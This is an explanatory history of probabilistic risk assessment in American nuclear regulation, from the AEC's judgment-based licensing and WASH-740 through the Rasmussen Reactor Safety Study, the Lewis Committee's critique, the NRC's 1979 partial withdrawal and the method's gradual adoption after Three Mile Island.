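# Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

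## How reactors were judged safe before 1975

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the danger posed by a complex system. Analysts list the ways the system can fail, estimate how often each failure would occur and how much harm it would do, and add up the results. The first full application to nuclear power was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400, or the Rasmussen report). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it with Saul Levine of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published the final version. Critics attacked the study's data, calculations and confident summary, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for part of it. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly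 melted down after a combination of small mishaps and human error of the kind that Rasmussen's team had identified as a major source of risk. Over the next two decades, the NRC made PRA part of its ordinary practice.

Before the study, American regulators licensed reactors without calculating how likely a serious accident was. The AEC issued the licenses, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also required it to help a commercial nuclear industry grow. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) argue that a single agency could not reconcile these duties, and that the AEC gradually lost its credibility on safety as a result. They wrote as NRC staff historians, and most of what follows relies on their research in the AEC's internal papers.

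### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. In the light-water reactors that most American utilities bought, ordinary water carries heat away from the core, the part that holds the fuel. Operators or automatic systems can quickly stop the chain reaction by driving control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. Engineers call this a scram. The core still produces heat after a scram because fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, continue to decay, and control rods have no effect on decay. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, puts this decay heat at about 7 percent of the reactor's previous output at the moment of shutdown. For a reactor that produces 500 megawatts of heat, that is 35 megawatts that flowing water must remove.

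In a loss-of-coolant accident, the water that cools the core escapes, for example through a broken pipe. In the worst case the core can overheat within seconds, and it can melt if nothing replaces the water. Designers therefore added emergency core cooling systems, which flood or spray the core when the normal supply fails. They also enclosed the reactor in a containment building, a shell of steel and concrete as much as twenty stories high, to trap any fission products that escaped from the fuel and the reactor vessel.

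### Safety by judgment

The AEC relied on design basis accidents to decide whether a plant's protections were enough. Designers postulated a set of "credible" accidents and had to show that the plant could cope with each (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Loss of outside electrical power counted as credible, but a meteor strike, though possible, did not, so nobody had to design for it. Engineers used their judgment to decide which accidents were credible, made pessimistic assumptions about those, and called the approach deterministic. The companion principle was defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a release. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter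 of competent judgment."

Regulators would have liked to use probabilities. Soon after 1947 the advisory committee's predecessor grew worried about the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which made plutonium for weapons. It proposed an empty zone around every reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor needed a radius of five miles, and the zones soon extended beyond even the vast Hanford site. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the committee said in 1950 that its concerns would be settled if it were shown that disaster was only a one-in-a-million event.

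General Electric, which ran the Hanford reactors, tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster. In 1953 its statistics director proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, finding the probability of each, and combining them. The company gave up on producing realistic figures after eight months. As Bartel recounts, its staff could not think of every way a reactor could fail, and its failure records did not suit the calculation. None of its statisticians or engineers knew both reactors and statistics. Similar doubts lasted well into the 1960s. Stephen Hanauer, one of the Atomic Energy Commission's leading technical advisors, wrote that analysts could not yet be sure they had considered every way a plant might fail, that their models matched real accidents, or that they had adequate data on failure rates.

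### WASH-740 and the update nobody published

Even without probabilities, the AEC could estimate the consequences of an accident, and these estimates caused it trouble for almost twenty years. In the mid-1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million. Before Congress agreed to add $500 million of public money, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much damage it would do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report known as WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed that a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts lost its coolant, that emergency cooling and containment both failed, and that conditions outside were highly unfavorable. It calculated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the combined private and public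 coverage.

Their estimate of the likelihood was an educated guess, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Bartel reports that some of the experts they consulted refused to give a number because doing so would imply that the likelihood could be known. Congress passed the insurance law, the Price-Anderson Act, with little debate. Opponents of nuclear power remembered the estimate of 3,400 deaths but not its caveats. Time magazine later wrote that the example had probably done more than any other argument to turn people against nuclear plants.

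In 1964 Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked, almost in passing, for an update before the insurance law came up for renewal, and the AEC repeated the exercise with larger reactors. Some officials expected lower damage estimates because designers had improved containment and other safety features. But the Brookhaven team did not count on equipment that might fail, and a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts held far more radioactive material than the one in the 1957 report. According to Walker, the new worst case could cause as many as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

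Publishing these figures would give opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry, an argument against it. But if the AEC assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated damage outside the plant would be so small that the industry would hardly seem to need government insurance. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, hoped that a low probability would make the consequences less alarming, and he turned to a contractor, the Planning Research Corporation.

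From about 1,500 reactor-years of experience, the contractor's analysts concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. The figure can be reconstructed by assuming that no catastrophe had occurred in that time. If the true rate were one in 500, one would expect three catastrophes in 1,500 reactor-years, and the probability of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. The limit was therefore this high because data were scarce. The analysts believed that the real risk was smaller but could not show how much smaller. As Wellock points out, a limit of one in 500 would allow two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors.

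A second estimate, based on expert judgment and some failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The contractor's upper limit was 20 trillion times the lowest of these figures. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

In June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that major accidents now seemed less likely but could have greater consequences. The letter contained none of Brookhaven's damage figures. One commissioner, John Palfrey, had argued for publication. He told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear. He later gave way, and when an opponent of a California reactor asked him for the report, he answered that no new report existed. Walker concludes that the AEC had sound reasons to fear misuse of the figures and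 that scientists lost no vital insight by their absence, but he calls the concealment "inept as well as ill-advised." Industry had seen the drafts, and too many people on both sides knew about the work for it to stay secret.

### The China syndrome

Until 1966 the AEC could reply to WASH-740 that the containment building would almost certainly hold, whatever happened inside it. That year the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was reviewing two large plants, a third reactor at Dresden in Illinois and a second at Indian Point in New York, and its members asked what would happen if the core melted. Neither manufacturer had a satisfactory answer. Bigger cores produced more decay heat, and the manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor beneath it, a scenario that became known as the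 China syndrome. It might also set off a steam or chemical explosion that broke the building open. Defense in depth required containment to be independent of the systems inside it, but a core melt could defeat every barrier in turn.

Some committee members wanted plants that could survive a melted core. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" for Indian Point but did not regard it as a proven safeguard. General Electric preferred to make emergency cooling so redundant that the core would never melt, and to relax the demands on containment in exchange. It also urged the AEC to analyze a range of accidents by their probability, arguing that design basis accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supported this argument, though General Electric also stood to save money on containment. Beck answered that General Electric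 had missed the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective."

The commissioners asked the advisory committee to hold back a letter about its concerns and gave the question to a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Ergen's group reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable and emergency cooling reliable, but that containment could fail if the cooling did. The AEC did not accept General Electric's trade, but its rules moved in that direction. A 1965 draft of its design criteria had required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin." In the words of Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, safety had become "'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic.'" He concluded that reactor people could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue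 that it was too unlikely to matter.

This kind of argument needs evidence that the safeguards work and some idea of how often they fail, and the AEC had little of either. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho drained the water from a small, electrically heated model of a core and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core, and about 90 percent of it escaped through the same break as the original water. The tests showed that the analysts' methods had not predicted what happened. They did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant, because the model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the model differed from a real plant in other ways.

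Experts disagreed widely about how often safety systems would fail. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, warned that a reactor might fail to scram, or shut down quickly, after a routine upset such as the loss of feedwater. Plants had such upsets about once a year, and he estimated that about one scram in 1,000 would fail, so a fleet of 1,000 reactors might have one failure every year. His estimate allowed for common-cause failures, in which a single fault, such as a manufacturing defect, disables several redundant parts. General Electric put the odds of the accident at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure Hanauer called "nonsense." Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain settled on estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000. During this dispute the AEC staff wrote down an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident and one in ten million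 for any single scenario. Nobody could have verified that reactors met this goal without generations of operating experience.

### Why the AEC commissioned the study

By then others were trying to quantify risk. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed in 1967 to judge reactors against a curve that allowed large releases only at very low probabilities. Two years later Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in Los Angeles, compared the risks and benefits of many technologies and found nuclear power safer than almost all of them. The tools were also improving, notably the fault tree, a diagram that missile program engineers had used to trace a system's failure back to its parts.

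The pressure to act came from outside the AEC. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised him a new study. It planned to spend about $200,000 and assign a few staff members, but its overworked regulators made no progress. Meanwhile the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know why the AEC's environmental impact statements left out the most severe category of accidents, "Class 9." The AEC had omitted them because it put their probability at one in 100 million, a figure based on judgment. Levine, then on loan to the Joint Committee, persuaded the committee to press for a study too. In March 1972 Hanauer met Rasmussen to plan the work, and asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

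The AEC's leaders disagreed about what the study was for. Wellock's account of the dispute relies largely on the notebook of Tom Murley, a staff member who helped Rasmussen find people for the project. R. E. Hollingsworth, the general manager, hoped the result would bury WASH-740. James Schlesinger, the chairman, expected it to show that existing designs were far more cautious than necessary. Commissioner James Ramey, who remembered the 1965 fiasco, did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. Ramey also added a section comparing reactors with cars, airplanes and other everyday risks, which grew into the executive summary that critics later attacked. Levine and Hanauer had a different use in mind. Levine thought risk assessment could settle problems like the failed scram, on which regulators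 and manufacturers had only rival guesses, and could help the AEC's staff do their work better.

The wish to reassure the public prevailed. In the spring of 1973 a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for the 1965 update, and the AEC concluded that it would have to release it, including the estimate of 45,000 deaths. At the end of May Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate that a meltdown with serious health effects had a probability of one in a million, and that a worst case of 1,400 early deaths would occur once in 10 billion years. Ramey then consented. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work at that point, and Wellock calls the estimate "more judgment than method." In September Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. Before his team had finished a draft, the AEC began to write in its environmental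 impact statements that the Reactor Safety Study would address the probability of Class 9 accidents.

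## The case against the study, and what regulators withdrew in January 1979

The NRC published the final version of the Reactor Safety Study on October 30, 1975. The agency's press release put the chance that a person living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and its chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work." In January 1979 the NRC stated that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Hendrie (1979), by then the chairman, sent the policy statement to three congressional subcommittees on January 18.

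The study drew criticism from many directions. Its reviewers included the Environmental Protection Agency, a study group of the American Physical Society, the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which published a critique in 1977. Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, mainly about the study's executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC responded by setting up a Risk Assessment Review Group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara.

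The NRC asked the Lewis Committee to clarify what the study had achieved, to assess the reviewers' comments and the replies to them, and to advise whether and how regulators should use the method. The NRC chose seven members with different backgrounds. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven had been associated with the study, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton had criticized it. Lewis had signed the Physical Society's report. The other members were William Rowe of the Environmental Protection Agency, Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and Fredrik Zachariasen of the California Institute of Technology. The committee delivered its findings in September 1978 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

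### Missing accidents and shared causes

Critics doubted that anyone could list all the ways a reactor might fail, a problem General Electric had been unable to solve in the 1950s. Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees, which follow an accident forward from its first upset. For a real plant, such diagrams contain perhaps billions of possible paths. The team kept relatively few and maintained that the rest together added little risk.

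Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt this, but they did not verify it. They considered mathematical completeness impossible and asked instead whether the team had missed anything large enough to double the total risk. Nobody had demonstrated such an omission in the three years since publication, but some members still had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up."

Von Hippel went further in a footnote. Several hundred reactor-years without a core melt showed that melts were rare, but the study put their frequency well below anything this record could establish. He doubted that analysis of so complex a machine could ever justify high confidence that melts were that much rarer.

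The dispute over common-cause failures was sharper because so much of the claimed safety depended on redundancy. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in 100, its probability is one in a million. If a fire can cause all three at once, the probabilities cannot be multiplied this way. The team replied that it did not need to list shared causes separately, because they belonged in the failure estimates for each component and system, and that it had set bounds on their effect. According to the committee, the team had done this only for accident sequences it had already selected on other grounds. A shared cause might set off a sequence that the team had discarded as too improbable.

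The committee criticized the square-root rule most harshly. Under this rule, the team took the geometric mean of a very low and a very high estimate. For the failure of three neighboring control rods, the rule gave a probability of one in a billion, while an ordinary average of the same two estimates would have given about one in a million. The members wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind." They also regretted that the NRC staff had kept defending the calculation.

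They preferred a later staff analysis of the failed scram, the accident over which E. P. Epler and General Electric had disagreed widely. Inspectors had once found the scram system of an American-designed reactor in Germany inoperable during a test. One such event in 659 reactor-years gives a rate of about 0.0015 per reactor-year. With monthly tests, a fault would go undetected for an average of two weeks, or one twenty-sixth of a year. The chance that the system would be out of order when needed was therefore about six in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate. A rate based on one event is weak evidence, but readers can check each step. The result also suggests that the study's figure for the whole scram system was not wildly wrong, even though the calculation behind it was indefensible.

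### The fire at Browns Ferry

In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours the operators lost control of the last four of eleven relief valves and could no longer keep the reactor at low pressure. Their only source of replacement water was a pump not intended for this purpose and too small for the long term. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

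Fire does not appear in the study as an important cause of accidents. In an appendix to the final version, the team calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had about one chance in 300 of melting the core. Part of this calculation covered the possibility of the last four valves failing earlier, when the core was boiling off water faster. The team treated the time of failure as random, with an average equal to the observed five and a half hours, which makes the probability of an earlier failure 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent.

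But the valves all worked by compressed air from a shared tank, and they failed because it had run out, not at random. Lewis and his colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next. They declined to say whether the estimate of one in 300 was too high or too low, because they could find few truly random elements in what had happened.

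Earthquakes raised the same problem on a larger scale, because an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. The team had concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk, partly because at least two safety systems would have to fail. But it had estimated the chance of a double failure with the square-root rule and had neglected the number of different pairs that could fail. The committee cited a 1976 analysis by Hsieh and Okrent, two researchers in Los Angeles, which used different assumptions and found that earthquakes might matter a good deal. The committee did not decide between the two results and asked for a better investigation.

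### Thin data and narrow error bounds

Reactors had not run long enough to supply failure rates for most of their parts, so the team borrowed data from other industries and used expert judgment where it had none. Some critics dismissed these judgments as mere opinion, but the committee sided with the team. It argued that experienced people can estimate probabilities well, citing the close match between betting odds and horse race results. It made an exception for events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. It also excused some badly fitted statistical curves because they would rarely be wrong by more than a factor of two or three.

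It found the team's defense of fault trees less convincing. The team had published 50 comparisons in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the prediction. But these involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose reliability depended on one part with a known failure rate, so they did not test how well the method worked on a reactor.

The team had put the uncertainty in its final probability at a factor of five. The committee was certain that this was too small but could not supply a better figure in the time it had. The team had not always carried uncertainties through to the end of the calculation, and the square-root rule had hidden others. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 more without widening the error bounds. One of the two had an automatic pump shutoff that cut the calculated probability of a core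 melt after a failed scram by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked this device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.

### How many people would die

Critics of the health estimates objected to choices that lowered the estimated deaths. The team assumed that hospitals across the country would give the most heavily exposed people careful supportive treatment. With minimal treatment, about three times as many would die within 60 days. The committee thought the assumption reasonable but noted that nobody had demonstrated such a response or even planned it well.

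For cancers that appear years later, the team assumed that a given dose adds a fixed number of cases, whatever the existing cancer rate. The alternative assumption is that radiation multiplies the existing rate, which rises steeply with age. Applying it to all cancers would raise the estimate by a factor of about 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years, and by a factor of four if it lasted for life. The team also assumed that radiation received slowly causes fewer cancers, in some cases only a fifth as many. Its medical advisers had recommended this reduction, and the team omitted it from its upper limits.

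The committee had no biologists and did not choose between the models. After talking to specialists, it concluded that most informed opinion on cancers from slow exposure would lie within five times the study's figures, and certainly within ten. The study team's range was narrower because its advisers had not represented the full spread of expert views. This uncertainty added to the uncertainty about how often a core would melt.

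### Peer review and the executive summary

In 1975 the NRC said the team had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments on the draft. The team had grouped similar comments and answered each group in an appendix. Lewis and his colleagues accepted this practice in general but found that the team had sometimes ignored or evaded good criticism.

Their clearest example was contaminated groundwater. Reviewers had asked about it, and the team answered that radioactive strontium would stay well below the permitted concentration even in a fairly small river, with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second, or about 32 billion liters a day. But the study's own figures implied a release of more than 100 curies a day. In that river, the concentration would be about three billionths of a curie per liter, ten times the limit then in force.

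One company's reviewer told the committee that he had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version. But he judged 14 deficiencies adequately answered and another four adequately revised, which would leave 27, not 34, though still more than half.

The committee put only part of the blame on the team. Few organizations had the resources to review so large a study, and many of the country's experts worked for the reactor industry. The members complained that a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything." Part of the NRC staff had developed what the committee called a siege mentality. Readers who wanted to check a calculation had to trace it through the main report and eleven appendices without an index.

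Most people read only the executive summary, which compared reactor risks with everyday ones. Its figures counted early deaths but not later cancers. Reviewers had repeatedly asked the team to label the figures "early fatalities," but it had not. The NRC had since defended the summary in correspondence as a fair explanation of the study for laymen. The committee called the summary a poor description of the study, written to soothe the public, and thought the NRC should have published any comparison with everyday risks separately.

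### The committee's verdict

The Lewis Committee could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. Accident sequences the study had missed and failures with a shared cause would make the true risk higher than the estimate. Pessimistic assumptions inherited from regulation and operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, would make it lower. The committee had no way to weigh these errors against each other, and was sure only that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

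They praised the method itself. They considered fault trees and event trees, combined with adequate data, the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities, and thought the NRC should use them more widely and move faster. Von Hippel's doubt about very low totals was the only recorded dissent. The study had already shown its practical value by identifying a check valve problem as the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one of its two reactors. The affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978. Finding and correcting this kind of weak point did not require trusting the estimate of total risk.

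The committee therefore recommended that the NRC use the method to write new safety requirements, re-examine old ones, evaluate new designs and direct research. It said regulators should generally avoid using absolute probabilities for a plant's subsystems unless they had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty. Where data were poor, they could still use the method to map possible accidents or set limits on a probability, provided they stated plainly what they did not know.

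The committee also faulted the NRC for neglecting the study's findings. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small loss-of-coolant accidents, human errors and transients (upsets such as a loss of feedwater) contributed substantially to the risk, but neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had adequately adjusted their priorities.

The committee was uncertain about human error. None of its members was an expert on the subject, and they were surprised that so few reviewers had commented on it. They suspected that the study had underrated operators' ability to rescue a plant, but warned that operators might also make an accident much worse in ways that were hard to analyze. They saw no easy way to balance these possibilities.

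### The commissioners disagree

The Commission discussed its response in public on December 14, 1978. In the unofficial transcript (NRC, 1978), Dell Bunch, who presented the staff's draft statement, admits that his colleagues could not agree on what the Lewis Committee had said. People seemed to read their existing views into its report.

Commissioner John Ahearne noticed that the draft criticized what the Commission and its staff had said about the executive summary but not the summary itself. Bunch answered that the study group had written it, not the AEC or the NRC. Ahearne asked Bunch whether he was sure that none of the writers had worked for either agency, and Bunch conceded that some had been on loan from one of the agencies.

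Ahearne also questioned how the NRC had come to endorse the study in 1975. Shortly before publication, a few staff members had spent two weeks reviewing the proofs, but did not have the executive summary or the details of the consequence calculations. Bunch described their report as cautionary. Ahearne then read part of it aloud, including the finding that the methodology was "appropriate and was correctly applied."

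The hardest question was whether the study's numbers could still be used to rank accidents by importance if nobody trusted the total. Lewis had told the Commission that he personally was moving away from the view that they could. If the uncertainty about one accident sequence was a factor of 100, he did not see how anyone could compare it with another. Bunch objected that the committee's finding about small breaks, transients and human error made no sense unless the numbers had some validity.

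Hendrie refused to let one member's remarks override a text that the whole committee had negotiated. Commissioner Peter Bradford replied that the other members had been at the table when Lewis spoke, and only Kouts had expressed any doubt. Levine, the study's co-director, cited the recommendation that allowed a qualified use of the method where data were poor. Ahearne thought this applied to future analyses, not to the figures already in the study.

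Hendrie added that uncertainties in the data would largely cancel in a comparison. This holds when the sequences share an error. If the failure rate for a pump is wrong, the estimates for every sequence that depends on the pump shift in the same direction. An error that affects only one sequence, such as a bad estimate for the control rods, can change the ranking. Lewis's objection applies to errors like this.

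The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the Commission to treat the study as discredited. It argued that the Commission would then have to open a formal rulemaking, because the NRC's belief in the safety of reactors depended on the study. Bunch said that most of the staff rejected the word "discredited" and that the study had only supplemented licensing decisions. But he said one staff office would have barred any use of the study's numbers until the main inputs were revalidated.

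During the meeting, which ended without a decision, Bradford read out a recent staff report about a member of the public who had asked for AEC reports on reactor safety. The NRC had sent the executive summary, apparently without the committee's criticism of it. The staff promised to check.

### The statement of January 18, 1979

Five weeks later the Commission went further than its staff had proposed and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary." It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate and promised to make effective review part of its risk assessment program. It also promised to check its past letters and statements about the study and correct them where necessary.

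The Commission accepted the committee's conclusion that nobody should use the study's absolute risk values uncritically in regulation or public policy. It added that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. The committee had not said this so bluntly, but it is a fair inference from the committee's findings.

The Commission did not withdraw the rest of the study. In the statement Hendrie sent to Congress, the Commission said it expected staff to use the study's component parts wherever the data and techniques were good enough. It also supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking."

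*Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, a memorandum issued the same day by the Commission's secretary (Chilk, 1979), set out the practical terms. The staff had to send the committee's report and the new statement to every known recipient of the study, and could distribute further copies only with both attached. Staff members who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to state how uncertain the study's results were and mention the difficulty, raised in von Hippel's footnote, of placing high confidence in estimates far below the values set by experience.

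The staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements if they took account of the criticisms, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. They could not base the licensing of an individual site on the study's consequence model until the model had been refined and tested. The Commission also ordered a review of past reliance on the study and asked what research would improve the data, including data on human behavior. It told the staff to give special attention to the uses the Lewis Committee had recommended, and to write detailed procedures for risk assessment by June 30, 1979.

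### Was the method dead?

The Commission rejected one number and one summary, restricted the use of other numbers, and asked for more work with the method. Together, these documents do not support the claim that the NRC had put an end to PRA.

The study had also played little part in NRC decisions, according to a staff survey that an NRC lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), sent to a licensing appeal board in March 1979. Harold Denton, who directed reactor regulation, had found many mentions of the study but only a few cases in which it played a substantive role, though its use was increasing. The three uses that needed reconsideration concerned the proposed Clinch River reactor, the safety goal for failed scrams, and the reliability of direct-current power supplies. Denton acknowledged that some people thought the study had been more influential. One of them, D. L. Basdekas, had argued that reliance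 on it contributed to faulty decisions and to misleading statements to Congress.

Even so, the new rules could easily have discouraged engineers from using the study's probabilities. An engineer who wanted to use one now had to address the committee's criticisms and find another principal basis for the decision. The engineer's office had to consult a review committee if it had questions about the rules. Traditional engineering judgment faced no such new conditions. The NRC's press release also gave readers little reason to think that the method had a future. Its four numbered points listed what the Commission was withdrawing or correcting, and the support for wider use appeared only after them, on the last page.

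The Commission quoted the Lewis Committee's praise for the study at length, but neither its policy statement nor its instructions to staff mentioned small breaks or transients, or the charge that the NRC had neglected them. The instructions asked in general terms for risk assessment to help set research and inspection priorities. The staff's procedures were not due for another three months when the accident at Three Mile Island began on March 28 with a transient, the loss of feedwater.

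## The case that institutions and savings brought the method into regulation

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, the operators turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of the fuel melted. The inquiries that followed urged the NRC to use PRA more.

Many people in the field concluded that the accident had rescued the method. In August 1990 the NRC's executive director sent the commissioners a report by a committee under Herbert Kouts, who had also served on the Lewis Committee (Taylor 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*). According to the report, the NRC had in effect rejected the Reactor Safety Study in January 1979 and told its staff to avoid the method, and the accident "reversed" this policy. But the Commission's documents from that month contain no such ban.

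The pace of change after the accident also fits poorly with a sudden reversal. *The nuclear industry's transition to risk-informed regulation and operation* (Kadak and Matsuo, 2007) describes a gradual transition over twenty years, with few changes to the regulations themselves. On this view, the accident created an opportunity for PRA, but most of the adoption came from the routine work of NRC staff and from utilities that found the method could save them money.

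### Research and the first plant-by-plant studies

Saul Levine, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study with Rasmussen, was running the NRC's research office by 1976 and had tried to fix the study's weaknesses. Robert Budnitz, another member of the Lewis Committee, joined the office as deputy director in 1978 and later ran it. After the Commission's statement of January 1979, the office started programs on earthquakes at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and on fire and human error at Sandia National Laboratories. Bartel writes that most of this work began two months after the statement, because of the accident. But the Lewis Committee had already raised all three subjects, so the accident probably affected the timing of the research more than its content.

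In 1980 the NRC adopted an action plan based on the lessons of the accident. Under the plan, contractors drew event trees and fault trees for several operating plants. The NRC also told owners of pressurized-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, to analyze their auxiliary feedwater systems with a simpler version of the same method. These systems supply water when the main feedwater pumps stop, and at Three Mile Island a maintenance error had blocked the supply. Analysts now had to examine each plant's own pumps, valves and power supplies instead of extending results from one plant to another. The Kouts committee later listed extra redundancy in feedwater systems among the improvements that came from PRA.

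Utilities soon commissioned their own studies. After the accident, the NRC considered additional safeguards for two plants with unusually large populations nearby, Zion near Chicago and Indian Point near New York City. These included filtered vents that would relieve pressure in the containment building while trapping most of the radioactive material. The owners responded with full PRAs, completed in 1981 and 1982. These studies examined accidents caused by fires and earthquakes, which Rasmussen's team had treated only sketchily, as well as those caused by equipment failures. They also gave the owners evidence that the costly safeguards would reduce risk very little. After long hearings in which the PRA was central evidence, the Commission let Indian Point keep operating.

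The industry as a whole used PRA for a similar purpose. In 1981 the industry began the Industry Degraded Core Rulemaking program, a study of accidents that damage the core. By 1984 the program concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely, that they would release much less radioactive material than earlier studies calculated, and that the risk was far below the NRC's interim safety goals. As Bartel notes, the industry hoped these conclusions would prevent new rules on severe accidents. Utilities therefore had a financial reason to use PRA well before it shortened any outage.

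In February 1984, five years after the accident, the NRC's research office reviewed the method's use in a draft report, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. The report, which Budnitz helped write, described PRA as "a widely used discipline" in regulation and listed studies of failed scrams, power failures, backup feedwater, emergency planning and many other problems. It warned readers not to take a PRA's single best estimate as given, and acknowledged that the NRC had not used the accumulated findings comprehensively. This admission is somewhat more credible because it came from the office with the greatest interest in the method's success.

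The same few people stayed involved in risk assessment. Kouts and Rasmussen chaired the panels at a workshop on the 1984 draft, and both later served on the committee that reviewed the NRC's next large risk study. They had the knowledge and the positions to keep the work going when there was no pressure from accidents or critics.

### Failed scrams and station blackouts

Experts had disagreed about failed scrams since E. P. Epler's warning in 1969. In February 1983 the automatic scram at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice within four days, and both times the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The following year the NRC issued a rule on failed scrams that required pressurized-water reactors to have equipment, separate from the scram system, to start the auxiliary feedwater and stop the turbine. Boiling-water reactors, which make steam directly in the core, needed an automatic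 shutoff for the pumps that circulate water through it, as one of Rasmussen's two plants already had.

PRA had changed this dispute by letting regulators weigh how much each piece of equipment would reduce the risk against what it would cost. They no longer had to decide whether a failed scram was "credible." The scram failures at Salem gave them a more direct reason to act than the accident at Three Mile Island, where the scram had worked.

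A station blackout is the loss of all alternating current at a plant, from both the grid and the plant's emergency diesel generators. Under the design basis approach, engineers assumed that the outside supply would fail and that one more component would fail with it, which could be one diesel but not both. PRA counted the case in which both fail. Suppose, for illustration, that outside power fails once in ten years and that each of two diesels fails to start one time in 40. If the diesels fail independently, both will be out one time in 1,600, and the plant will black out about once in 16,000 years. If a tenth of each diesel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, a blackout will occur about once in 3,300 years.

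In 1975, Rasmussen's team identified station blackout as an important path to a core melt, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988, nine years after Three Mile Island. The rule required each plant to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover. That time depended on the number and reliability of the plant's generators, how often the plant was likely to lose outside power and how long restoring that power would probably take. In effect, the NRC wrote the main inputs of a PRA into a regulation.

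### The safety goals

Regulators who calculate risk also have to decide how much of it is acceptable. In August 1986, the Commission issued a policy statement that set two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

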